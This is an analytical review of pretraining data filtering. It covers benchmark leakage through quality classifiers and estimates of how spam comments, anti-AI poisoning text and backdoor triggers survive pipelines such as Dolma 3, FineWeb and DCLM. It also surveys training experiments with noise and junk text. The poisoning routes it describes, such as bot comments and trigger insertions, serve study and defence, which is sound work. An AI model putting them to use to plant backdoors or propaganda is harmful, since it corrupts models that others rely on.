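Quality classifiers can rank benchmark questions above most web pages. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GAPERON*, a report on a set of French and English models. They mixed 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, into 99,965 FineWeb pages and ranked all 100,000 documents with four classifiers. Fifteen questions came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ten from GPQA (very difficult science questions). DCLM's classifier placed every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5 percentiles. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked benchmark questions high, though less consistently.

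If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents, any text that always ranks in that group becomes about 20 times as common. The 25 MMLU and GSM8K questions would go from 0.025% of the documents to 0.5%. For both classifiers, the examples of good text somewhat resemble exam material, since one classifier was trained on answers to questions and the other on ratings of educational value.

A worked exercise is good teaching text, so ranking it highly isn't a mistake in itself. But developers judge filters by benchmark scores, and a filter that concentrates leaked questions can raise those scores without making the model more capable. This matters because the gains from filtering can be small. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) reports that filtering FineWeb with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers improved a 7-billion-parameter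 model by 0.5% and 1.5%.

It is unclear how much of any gain comes from leaked test questions. OLMo 2's developers used DCLM's classifier, and Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in its training data, compared with 1% in its predecessor's. But the two corpora differ in other ways, and some matches were stock phrases, which aren't evidence of a leak. OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the others. EuroLLM, which was trained on different data, scored 6.4 points higher on the same questions, so they may be easier, or they may have leaked into both models' training data.

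*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) offers another hint that DCLM's advantage doesn't come entirely from its content. Models pretrained on DCLM's corpus scored 53.4% on MMLU, compared with 42.9% for FineWeb-Edu's. When an already trained model looked up passages in each corpus while answering, it scored 74.5% with DCLM's and 75.2% with FineWeb-Edu's. The two corpora seem about equally rich in the facts MMLU tests, so the difference in pretraining may have come partly from how the text presents those facts.

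Some developers openly train classifiers to select text that resembles exam questions. *Fasttext vs BERT*, an experiment log, describes two classifiers that were given MMLU questions as examples of good text. The one built on BERT, a neural network that takes word order into account, selected slightly better training data than the one built on fastText. A stronger classifier can measure resemblance more accurately, but the developer still has to choose what the text should resemble.

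Godey's team instead had a language model rate pages for accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, and trained a classifier on the ratings. This classifier did not rank the planted questions noticeably higher. An AI judge tended to prefer text from the team's models to text from comparable models, but the team's models scored lower on benchmarks. The team suspects that its choice of data explains much of the gap, although it lists other possible causes. Developers who compete on benchmarks therefore have little incentive to adopt a broader definition of quality.

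### How classifiers fare on noise, spam and obfuscated text

**Random noise** should score badly because it rarely appears among the good examples, but this is only an expectation. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* notes that the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu scores barely distinguish one low-quality page from another. Scrambled text is a harder case for fastText, which largely ignores word order. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on scrambled documents but did not report what scores a classifier would give them. There seems to be no public figure for how much of either kind of noise a quality classifier lets through, except in simulations of the whole Dolma 3 pipeline.

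**Web spam** is the main reason some developers add a classifier, as in *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model. The developers' first fastText classifier also threw out legitimate short texts. Their final one agreed with a slower, more accurate model on 94.4% of decisions. This agreement rate measures how well one classifier copies another, and the developers don't report what share of spam either one caught.

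The nearest thing to such a figure comes from Godey and colleagues' test of their own classifier. Of 1,462 pages that the rating model had labelled low-quality, the classifier put 77 in the high-quality group and 463 in the middle group. A pipeline that kept only the high-quality group would therefore admit about 5% of these pages, and one that also kept the middle group would admit about 37%. But "low-quality" covers much more than spam, and the labels come from a language model that can make mistakes. The classifier also scores only the first 512 tokens, so the test can't detect spam at the bottom of a long page, such as the casino advertisements in the comments on the brake guide.

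**Obfuscated text** fares differently against quality classifiers depending on how it was altered. Swapping a quarter of the words made passages less like educational pages, and in ShieldFont's test only about one in ten previously accepted passages still passed FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Restyling made pages more like educational ones and helped 6% of rejected pages past the same classifier. There appears to be no public test of either DCLM's or FineWeb-Edu's classifier on invisible characters or look-alike letters. Nor has anyone published a test of fluent pages with the right style but false claims, which a score for resemblance is least likely to catch.

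## Simulations that follow inserted text through a whole pipeline

A casino advertisement in the comments under the brake guide reaches a model only if the site accepts the comment, a crawler stores the page, the extraction tool keeps the comment, and the page passes every later filter. A test of one filter covers only one of these steps, so it can be a poor guide to the outcome. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with text from Poison Fountain, the service that supplies crawlers with faulty material. Run on its own, DCLM's quality classifier kept 42.6% of the text, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. But only 0.1% of the Poison Fountain text got through the whole DCLM pipeline, mainly because of a different rule.

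### Comments on ordinary web pages

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a stranger's comment ends up in a corpus. Their method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page kept})$$

Each factor is a share of the pages that passed the steps before it, so the product allows for the overlap between filters.

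The team scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot for signs of a comment section. On the pages that had one, they replaced the comments with a question and answer averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the altered pages through the extraction tool and filters behind Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3. They worked only on stored copies, so no live website received any of this text.

| Step | Share that passes | Left from 100,000 crawled pages |
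|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The inserted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes the heuristic filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the whole chain keeps about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the measured rates support the lower figure.

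Most of the loss comes at the first step, because few pages have comments. A comment already on a page has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus. It may also appear there more than once, since Dolma 3's developers include up to seven copies of high-scoring pages, according to *Olmo 3*.

### The page matters more than the comment

Pages with their original comments passed the three filters 7.2% of the time, so the filters would have removed about 93% of these pages whatever the inserted text said. This would be expected from filters that score whole documents, since 37 words are a small part of most pages. If the brake guide is long and well written, its score helps the casino advertisement under it pass.

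Graf and colleagues say that the inserted text had no significant effect on filtering. That is a little too strong, because the share of pages that survived fell from 7.2% to 5.5%, so about a quarter of the pages that would have survived did not. They report no statistical test, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop if they filtered all of the roughly 4,400 pages that the table implies. Replacing several real comments with short inserted ones could make a page shorter or more repetitive, but they don't examine the cause.

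Zhang and colleagues found similarly small effects when they compared documents from three published poisoning attacks with clean versions of the same documents. Survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned versions survived more often. For one attack, the only filter that made a difference was a perplexity filter, which the pipelines they reproduced don't have.

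The English filter is the clearest example of comments being lost because of the page they are on. It removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, and an English comment on a Turkish page is removed with the page. Without that filter, the overall figure would be about 0.33% if the other rates stayed the same, but they might change because the quality classifier learned mostly from English examples. Graf and colleagues suggest that models for less widely used languages could be more exposed, because less text can make up a large share of what is online in those languages.

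### Is 0.13% a lot?

The paper compares its estimate of 0.13% with Wikipedia, which earlier research had studied as a way to poison training data. Wikipedia makes up about half that share, 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents. But the 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, most of which never reach the corpus, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the documents that remained after heuristic filtering and deduplication.

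The gap is much wider on a common base. Of 100,000 crawled pages, 284 with an inserted comment pass the heuristic and English filters. *Olmo 3* reports that 15.1% of all crawled pages get that far, which would be 15,100 of the 100,000. Pages with inserted comments would then make up about 1.9% of the stored web pages, roughly 28 times Wikipedia's share. This assumes that deduplication removes pages with and without inserted comments at the same rate. Graf and colleagues found that document-level deduplication made no difference to survival, but their sample was small, and deduplication removes far more from the full crawl.

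However, both 0.13% and 1.9% are upper limits that assume someone has commented on every page with a comment section, which for Common Crawl would mean tens of millions of pages in a single snapshot. A campaign that reached one in a thousand of those pages would affect about 0.00013% of the crawl. Such a small share could still matter, because an earlier experiment used about 250 documents to implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

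The ceiling is probably too high, because many pages with comments don't accept them from strangers. Of the 372,883 comment pages listed in an appendix to the paper, only 84,429 (23%) let people post without an account. Applying that share to the 3.4% lowers the overall estimate to about 0.03%. This adjustment is rough, because the appendix lists twice as many comment pages as the main text has pages of any kind, so the two must describe different samples. It may also lower the estimate too much, since anyone can open an account on many sites. On the other hand, a stored copy of a page doesn't show whether the site has a spam filter or a moderator who quickly deletes junk. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that such protections could make their estimate too high.

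### Other pipelines would give other numbers

The estimate also depends on the extraction tool. In *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark of such tools, the one used for Dolma 3 kept 22.8% of the passages it should have dropped, two to three times the share kept by other leading tools. A stricter tool might keep fewer than 71.9% of the comments, though a tool can remove more menus and footers without removing more comments. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool behind FineWeb as designed to capture comments along with lists and tables.

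In the same study, researchers ran three extraction tools on the same crawl, then applied DCLM's filters to each output. Of all the pages that survived, 61% did so with only one of the three tools. The resulting models scored about the same on standard benchmarks, so a developer has little reason to notice the difference. The researchers recommend combining the pages from all three tools, which increased the amount of text by up to 71%, but a bad page can then get in if it passes the filters with any one of the tools.

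Nobody outside the large AI companies can run HALFLIFE on those companies' pipelines, so Graf and colleagues use Common Crawl as a stand-in for the companies' crawlers, which may visit different sites, return more often and feed different filters. The 0.13% is therefore an estimate for one open pipeline, and the figure for a commercial model could be several times higher or lower.

### Advertisements

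Graf and colleagues found that paid advertisements don't work as a way to get text into Common Crawl, even though an advertiser can buy space on thousands of sites at once. They examined about a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages. Nearly 93% were empty placeholders, which a browser fills by running a script after the page opens, and Common Crawl doesn't run such scripts. Most of the rest were too unclear to classify, a few were images, and none contained an advertisement in text form.

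They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, as some other crawlers do. Most slots filled, but about three-quarters of them displayed content in a separate frame from another site, which doesn't become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% contained text. The researchers read it and found only links that Google shows when no advertiser has bought the slot, and stray fragments of code.

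So a casino's paid banner beside the brake guide adds nothing to the corpus, but the same message posted by a bot as a comment may get in. This result applies only to ads that networks place automatically. The study did not cover sponsored articles or affiliate links, which a site's owner adds to the page.

### What happens when a model rewrites the page

The team tested how rewriting web pages before training affects inserted text. They took pages that had already passed every filter, at least 250 for each of four kinds of insertion, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia.

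| Inserted text | What had to survive | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | The trigger and the garbled text | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeat of the question | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A trigger with a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product beats another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed nearly all of the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the fluent claims. A paraphrase preserves meaning but changes wording, so it destroys insertions that depend on an exact string. The content of the harmful answers survived in 70% of cases, but the trigger meant to activate the behaviour usually didn't.

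This makes rewriting a reasonable defence against some backdoors but a weak one against promotion or propaganda, because a marketer's claim that one car brand is more comfortable than another doesn't depend on particular words. Rewriting also helps only when the new version replaces the old one. In several of the synthetic-data studies described earlier, developers trained on a mix of rewritten and unchanged pages, so an insertion could still enter through the unchanged text.

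### Text that crawlers actually collected

HALFLIFE is entirely a simulation. Zhang and colleagues instead looked for text that anti-AI tools had already placed online. They searched Reddit for public addresses where such a tool was running, found eight, and checked every page Common Crawl had stored from them.

Generated text from three of the eight sites reached the archive. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from these three sites, including 495 from the crawler trap Nepenthes and only 14 from Poison Fountain, which is advertised as an endless stream. The tools' own developers ran all three sites. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one generated its text in the browser, where Common Crawl couldn't collect it, and one returned only error messages. These counts don't show what commercial crawlers collected.

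The team also collected or generated about 2,000 documents from each tool and ran them through copies of three text pipelines. One tool, Iocaine, is a trap whose pages contain little except titles and links. C4 is an older web corpus filtered with simple rules.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
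| Random Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text seems to pass two of the pipelines more often than random web pages do, but part of the difference arises because only 28.1% of the random pages were in English. Assuming the pipelines kept only English pages, about 31% of the English pages passed FineWeb's filters and 54% passed C4's. Poison Fountain's text passed less often than those pages in FineWeb and about as often in C4.

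Poison Fountain's text imitates technical manuals, and the pipelines treated it much like real ones. The rule that removed most of it removed even more of the real documentation. None of the pipelines rejected the text for being wrong, although 69.6% of a hand-checked sample had at least one error of fact or logic.

Poison Fountain's code passed filtering at a much higher rate than its text. A copy of the StarCoder2 pipeline kept 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The share of samples with defects was about two-thirds both before and after filtering. This pipeline takes its code from public repositories, so the result applies only if someone uploads the faulty code there.

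Nepenthes produces text by chaining words that often follow one another, so the result makes sense only a phrase at a time. DCLM's pipeline kept 2.0% of this text and 5.9% of the Nepenthes pages in Common Crawl's archive, but only 1.2% of pages from the finished FineWeb corpus. A likely reason is that DCLM's fastText classifier largely ignores word order.

The researchers checked one of these rates against a released corpus. They searched two crawls' worth of FineWeb, more than 443 million documents, for 36 Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had stored in 2025. Their copy of the pipeline had kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages, so they could expect to find about one of the 36, and they found exactly one. It includes a sentence about the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas, and FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence. One page is too few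 to confirm the rate, but it proves that a crawler trap's output has reached a public training corpus.

### Defences

The most direct defence is to handle comments separately from the rest of the page, either by deleting them during extraction or by applying stricter filters to them. Some of the software for this already exists. Resiliparse, the extraction tool behind Dolma 3, has a setting for whether comment sections count as main content, and *Core functions* lists a similar one for Trafilatura, the tool behind FineWeb. This defence would also remove good comments. A reader's correction may be the most useful thing on the brake guide's page, and a forum consists almost entirely of what its visitors write. Graf and colleagues propose the defence but don't test how much text it would remove or how losing that text would affect models.

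They also suggest giving less weight to pages with open comment forms. This relies on a page's provenance, which a spammer can't change by writing better prose, but it penalises every small site that lets visitors post freely. Zhang and colleagues propose a narrower version, in which developers watch online communities for the addresses of poisoning tools and exclude those addresses. Judging by their own data, such a list would have large gaps. Two sites run by Iocaine's developer accounted for 4,353 of the 4,917 generated documents they found in Common Crawl, and no post in their Reddit data mentioned either site.

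Comparing snapshots of a page over time could reveal comments added between crawls. New comments are normal on an active site, though, so a developer would still need a way to tell which ones are suspicious. When Dolma 3's developers find near-identical copies of a page, they keep the most recent one, so a copy with a new spam comment can replace an older, cleaner copy. Keeping the older copy would avoid this but would also discard corrections and updates.

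Website owners can act before any of these steps by requiring accounts, limiting how often people post and removing repetitive messages. They have their own reason to do so, since spam annoys their visitors. The hobbyist who abandoned the brake guide won't do any of this. However, 85% of the comment pages in Graf and colleagues' appendix run on the same publishing software, so making its default settings safer could protect many sites, at least those that still install updates.

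## Training experiments with random and scrambled text

Most of the junk that gets past a filter has no particular target. To find out what it does to a model, researchers add a known amount of junk to a corpus, train a model on the mixture, and compare it with one trained without the junk. The results seem to conflict. In one study, a model trained on text that was one-fifth gibberish performed almost as well as normal. In another, junk reduced the knowledge a model stored to as little as a twentieth of the normal amount.

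### Random tokens in GPT-2

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) on OpenWebText, an open corpus of pages linked from Reddit. They added random tokens until these made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data, and measured each model's loss on clean text it hadn't seen. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

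With 5% noise the loss rose by about 0.2%, and with 20% noise by about 1%. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so at a loss of around 3, which is typical for such a model, a 1% rise means about 3% more perplexity. That is still a very small increase for a corpus that is one-fifth gibberish. Part of the rise occurred because the models all trained for the same number of steps, so those with more noise saw less real text. When Ru and colleagues compared models after equal amounts of clean text, the gap narrowed. They repeated the 5% test with a 774-million-parameter model, whose loss at the last checkpoint was 2.83 with noise and 2.82 without.

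They explain this by arguing that a model can treat noise and clean text separately if the two never overlap. If the text before a token is gibberish, it never occurs in a clean document, so whatever the model predicts there has no bearing on what it should predict after a real sentence. The loss on the mixture is then a weighted average:

$$L_{\text{mixture}} = \alpha\, L_{\text{noise}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{clean}}$$

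Here *α* is the share of noise. A model could still make its clean predictions worse by using capacity to fit the noise, but this would barely reduce its loss on the noise, because random tokens are close to unpredictable. Ru and colleagues prove that below a certain share of noise, doing so never lowers the overall loss. During training, the loss on the noise fell only very slowly.

The proof applies to the best possible model, which training may not find. It also assumes that noise is recognisable, but real decoding errors often aren't. On the Portuguese pages mentioned earlier, most of the text stays readable, so the damaged pages overlap heavily with clean ones.

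According to the paper's abstract, random noise may harm performance on practical tasks, but the results support this only weakly. The researchers froze each model and trained a small classifier on its internal output for four tasks. Three involved classifying the sentiment of film or product reviews, and the fourth involved sorting newsgroup posts by topic. The table gives average accuracy.

| Noise in the training data | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
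|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16% | 71.02% |
| 1% random | 71.28% | 71.55% |
| 5% random | 71.13% | 70.93% |
| 20% random | 71.26% | 71.26% |
| 5% Gaussian | 69.78% | 71.08% |

In the Gaussian noise, the token numbers cluster around the middle of the vocabulary, so the noise is more regular and easier to predict. The table shows only one clear drop, about 1.4 points, for this noise with the linear classifier. Even 20% random noise caused no drop. More than half of the 1.4 points comes from one task, rating film reviews on a five-step scale, and the drop disappears when a small neural network replaces the linear classifier. Ru and colleagues pretrained only one model per setting, so ordinary variation between training runs could account for some of the drop.

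The Gaussian model had a lower loss on clean text than the model trained with 5% random noise, but it did worse with the linear classifier. This suggests that loss and usefulness can diverge, at least slightly.

### When training breaks down

Noise can also make a training run fail. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) added random tokens to part of the training data for Meta's Llama 4 and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. In some runs the loss stopped falling, climbed and stayed high, a failure known as divergence. Runs that differ only in their random starting point can end differently, so the team repeated each setting 20 times.

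None of the runs on clean data diverged. With noise, the share of failed runs grew with the amount of noise and the size of the model, and adding layers raised the failure rate much more than making the layers wider. In the most fragile model, with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters, 15% of runs diverged at 5% noise. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, failed about as often as dense models. Even the models that did not diverge were worse at predicting clean text than models trained without noise.

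Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Ru's team to the narrow range of noise in the earlier study. The studies also differ in that Ru's team put the noise after the clean text, whereas Zhang's team mixed it into the clean documents, so gibberish and prose appeared in the same passage. The argument about separate kinds of text applies less clearly to Zhang's experiment.

This risk is real but probably manageable. Few filtered corpora are likely to contain close to 5% random tokens. Cleaning the data worked best, but the team also tested QK-layernorm, an existing technique that stops certain values inside the model from growing too large. In a 540-million-parameter model, it prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise, where all 20 runs had failed without it. Each run covered only about 5 billion tokens, so problems could still appear later in training.

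### Training on the unfiltered web

Most filter studies fix the amount of computation and ask which data gives the best model. To test their case against filtering, Mohri and colleagues asked instead how good a model a dataset can produce if computation is free:

$$L^{*}(D) = \min_{M,\,N}\; L(D, M, N)$$

*D* is the dataset, *M* the number of parameters and *N* the amount of training. The team approximated the minimum by training many models, from 15 million to 7 billion parameters, on random samples of Common Crawl of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. Most runs repeated the same text many times. The loss is an average over three cleaner corpora, so the unfiltered data could achieve a lower loss only by making a model better at predicting fairly good text.

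They compared the raw text of the smallest sample with the five filtered versions whose retention rates appear earlier. The 15-million-parameter model did worse when trained on the raw text than on four of the filtered versions, and the gap showed no sign of closing. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the raw text than with any filtered version, and larger models reached that point after less training. Raw text went from the worst of the six options with very little computation to the best with the most.

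The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which a large model soon memorizes, so the team repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline. The raw text still did better when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. This answers the concern about memorization for developers who are running out of text, but it is less convincing for those who have more good text than they have the compute to train on.

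The result also doesn't show that spam is useful training data, because filters remove a lot of good writing along with the bad. Training on the raw sample works better whenever the benefit of keeping that writing outweighs the harm from the junk.

### Adding junk to the sample

To measure the effect of junk by itself, the team took the 670-million-token sample and added either the invented words or the shuffled web pages described earlier. The largest dose of shuffled text was eight times the size of the sample, so only one token in nine was in its normal place.

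The 15-million-parameter model did worse with either kind of text at every dose. Invented words did less harm as model size increased, until the larger models nearly matched the one trained on the plain sample. A 20% dose even helped slightly. Mohri and colleagues suspect that this dose made the real text harder to memorise, or that the invented words happened to resemble natural text in length and spacing.

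Shuffled pages clearly helped larger models. At 330 million parameters, every mixture except the eightfold one overtook the plain sample after about 11 billion tokens of training. The eightfold mixture was still improving when the team stopped at 100 billion tokens, and they expect it would have overtaken the plain sample too.

The shuffled pages added new material with its vocabulary and subject matter intact, and the same pages in their normal order would presumably have helped more, so the result does not show that scrambling improves text. The plain sample was also a weak baseline, because training on it for 11 billion tokens meant repeating the same text about 16 times.

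The shuffled text had one lasting drawback. A model trained with twice the amount of shuffled text lost its advantage when the team scored only the first token of each page, where nothing yet indicates whether the words will be in order. This is the overlap problem again, but it hardly matters here because people rarely need a model to predict the first word of a page.

### Why size matters so much

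Mohri and colleagues offer a theory based on something much simpler than a language model: a linear map from an input to a prediction. The map's rank, *r*, is the number of independent patterns it can represent. They assume that the data comes from several tasks, that each task follows one pattern, and that inputs from different tasks are completely separable. The lowest error the map can reach is then

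$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^{2} + \text{unavoidable error}$$

where *ρ* is the number of patterns in the data and *σ*ⱼ² is the cost of leaving out pattern *j*, with the costliest pattern first.

Suppose that leaving out a junk pattern adds 9 to a map's error, because junk is so common, and leaving out two useful patterns adds 4 and 1. A map with room for one pattern learns only the junk. With room for two it also learns the first useful pattern, and with room for three it learns everything. Without the junk, room for two would have been enough to learn both useful patterns. Junk therefore takes up space that a small model needs for useful patterns, while a large model has room for both.

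The calculation fits the experiments well, but Mohri and colleagues devised it afterwards to explain them. It also assumes that junk can be separated from useful text, essentially as Ru's team did.

False statements about the same subject aren't separable in this way, and the paper uses a second model for them, in which a prediction is a vote among similar training examples. If 80% of the votes are right and a filter keeps wrong pages half as often as right ones, the right share rises to about 89%. If the filter keeps wrong pages twice as often as right ones, the share falls to about 67%. Filtering therefore reduces falsehood only if the filter keeps true pages more often than false ones. A classifier that responds mainly to style can't reliably do that.

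### How much computation would be enough

The team estimates that training on all of Common Crawl would beat training on the filtered part at around 10³⁰ FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. The estimate is based on when raw text overtakes text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules. For a 1-billion-parameter model, this took about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten over a sample of 10 billion. For an 80-million-parameter model, raw text never overtook filtered text on the largest sample. As the amount of text grows, raw text therefore needs a larger model as well as longer training to overtake filtered text.

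They extended the trend to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes over the data. Both gave roughly 10³⁰. They put the largest current training runs near 5 × 10²⁶, about 2,000 times less, and cited a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

The agreement between the two methods is less reassuring than it looks, because 10³⁰ operations could describe very different training runs. The usual approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Four passes over the whole crawl would then mean a model of about 170 trillion parameters, while 600 tokens per parameter would mean about 17 trillion parameters and some 40 passes. Both are far from anything the team trained, and the crawl is 24,000 times the size of their largest sample.

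The comparison behind the estimate was also only with a set of fixed rules. The team made no such projection for DCLM's full pipeline.

Other limits concern the data and the kind of training:

- The crawl dates from before 2023, so it contains little machine-written text and predates ShieldFont and Poison Fountain.
- The samples contain a much smaller share of duplicates than the full crawl.
- The team trained only dense models and stopped after pretraining, so the further training that produces a chatbot might change the result.

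The paper accepts that filtering still matters when computation is scarce. By its own estimate, that will include every developer for some years.

### Junk that looks like good text

Invented words are easy to tell from prose, but Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier tested junk that a model can't pick out. They generated biographies of fictional people and measured how many bits of fact a model stored per parameter. In the experiment on junk, one token in eight came from biographies the model was supposed to learn, and the rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, who each appeared so rarely that the model could learn almost nothing about them.

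The model saw each useful biography 100 times, as in the comparison run without junk, so the added junk made total training eight times as long. Even so, the amount of useful knowledge it stored fell by as much as a factor of 20. More training recovered most of the loss. Relative to the comparison run, the shortfall was a factor of 3 with 300 exposures, 1.5 with 600 and 1.3 with 1,000. But 1,000 exposures took 80 times as much training as the comparison run.

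Two variations suggest what caused the harm. When the junk came from only 1,000 people, repeated many times, it did no harm. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, the loss at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and at 300 exposures it disappeared. They compare the token to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page. The model learned from the data alone to prioritize text with the token.

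The biographies are artificial and the models were small by current standards, so the factor of 20 shouldn't be applied to a real corpus. But the junk, like pages mass-produced from a template such as the tax calculators described earlier, contains many details that no one will ever ask about. Random strings are a poor substitute for such pages in an experiment.

### Tweets at the end of training

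Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, further trained four finished chat models on 1.22 million tokens of posts from Twitter, now called X. The title borrows a term for the supposed effect of trivial online content on people. The study's main definition of junk was a short post with more than 500 likes, shares and replies. The control group was long posts with no likes, shares or replies. The researchers then repeated a small part of the training that makes a model follow instructions.

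The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four models. ARC-Challenge is the harder half of the school science questions, and the model was asked to reason in writing before answering them. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text.

| Text used for further training | ARC-Challenge | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long, unpopular tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 |
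| Ordinary web text (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Training on C4, a set of ordinary web text, lowered the model's science score by more than 10 points, over half of the 20-point gap between the original model and the worst version. Few people would call C4 junk, so this complicates the usual summary that junk lowered the score from 72.1 to 57.2. The RULER results are stronger evidence that the tweets do harm, because C4 lowered those scores only a little, while even randomly chosen tweets lowered them a lot.

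Much of the lower science score seems to come from the model answering without reasoning first. The model trained on junk did this in about three-quarters of its wrong answers, as one might expect after training on very short posts. Even with ten times as many instruction examples, it still scored 17 points below the original model.

The paper's most quoted claim, that junk gives models "dark traits", rests largely on its results for Llama. Llama's psychopathy score on a personality test was 39.7 after training on the control tweets and 75.7 after training on the junk. For Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size, the scores were 0.3 and 1.1. The original Llama scored 2.2, so even the control tweets raised its score sharply, which makes the score a poor measure of the effect of junk.

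Xing and colleagues now call their work a pilot study and say that it may not extend to other platforms, such as Reddit, which has longer posts and threaded discussions.

### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict between these studies can be explained by whether the model could distinguish the junk from the useful text. It could recognise a page of invented words within a few tokens, and such pages did little harm. It could not distinguish biographies of irrelevant people from useful ones unless the useful ones carried a tag, and without the tag the irrelevant biographies did great harm. Filters have the same strengths and weaknesses, which is a problem for developers. They most easily catch random noise, which would mostly have done little harm to a large model, and they often miss fluent junk, which takes up capacity the model could use for good text.

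The amount of computation matters nearly as much. In both Mohri's and Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, junk that hurt a model early in training hurt it much less later on. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) tried to express the effect of data quality as a formula, using translation and language models trained on data with several levels of added noise. They found that loss changes predictably with quality and that models tolerate moderate corruption. Lowering quality had an effect like using less data, but the effective amount of data fell less than proportionally with quality. Divergence was an exception to the general pattern, because larger models diverged more easily.

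The stage of training explains much of the harm from tweets. Ru's and Mohri's teams mixed their junk into a whole training run. Xing's team trained a finished model on nothing but tweets, which is more like an unusually careless model update than like pretraining on a web corpus with some spam in it. When the team cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a tenth, the gap between junk and control tweets fell from 18.7 points to 4.3 on RULER, but only from 4.6 to 4.1 on ARC-Challenge without written reasoning.

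Dilution mattered too. In a second version of the experiment, a language model sorted the tweets by content, and junk included clickbait, misinformation and spam-like promotion. Llama's science score was 67.7 after training on pure junk and 76.6 after training on the better tweets. When better tweets made up one-fifth of the mixture, the score was 77.6, so the harm to it had disappeared. This version is probably more relevant to web spam, which reaches a model mixed with vast amounts of other text.

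Finally, the studies measured different things. Average loss depends mostly on common words and ordinary grammar, so a model could forget many rare facts before its loss rose by 1%. Ru's four tasks wouldn't reveal this either, because judging the tone of a film review takes little factual knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li counted the facts directly, so their factor of 20 and Ru's 1% could both hold for the same model. Mohri's team ran three question-answering benchmarks and found roughly the same trends as in their loss figures, but the results had so much random variation that the team could have missed a modest decline in knowledge.

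### Does noise prepare a model for garbled input?

Ru and colleagues tested their models on clean text from Wikipedia and the scientific archive arXiv, which differed from the training corpus in subject and style. The models trained with random noise had a lower loss on this text than the model trained without it, and the researchers suggest that noise may make a model more robust. Because the test text was clean, the result has no direct bearing on whether a messy corpus helps a model handle misspelt questions from chatbot users.

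Direct tests are hard to find, and the closest work adds errors later, when a model is trained for a particular task. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) trained models for tasks such as translation and reading comprehension on text with artificial errors. They based the errors on collections of human-corrected writing, and compared this approach with automatically correcting the input first. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), a study of how language models handle words with scrambled letters, reviews similar research. Misspellings generally make models perform worse, and training on noisy text can reduce the effect.

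According to the same review, GPT-4 was the most resilient of the large models researchers had tested, and came close to human readers. This isn't evidence that messy pretraining data made it resilient, because OpenAI hasn't published what GPT-4 trained on, and its resilience could just as well come from its size.

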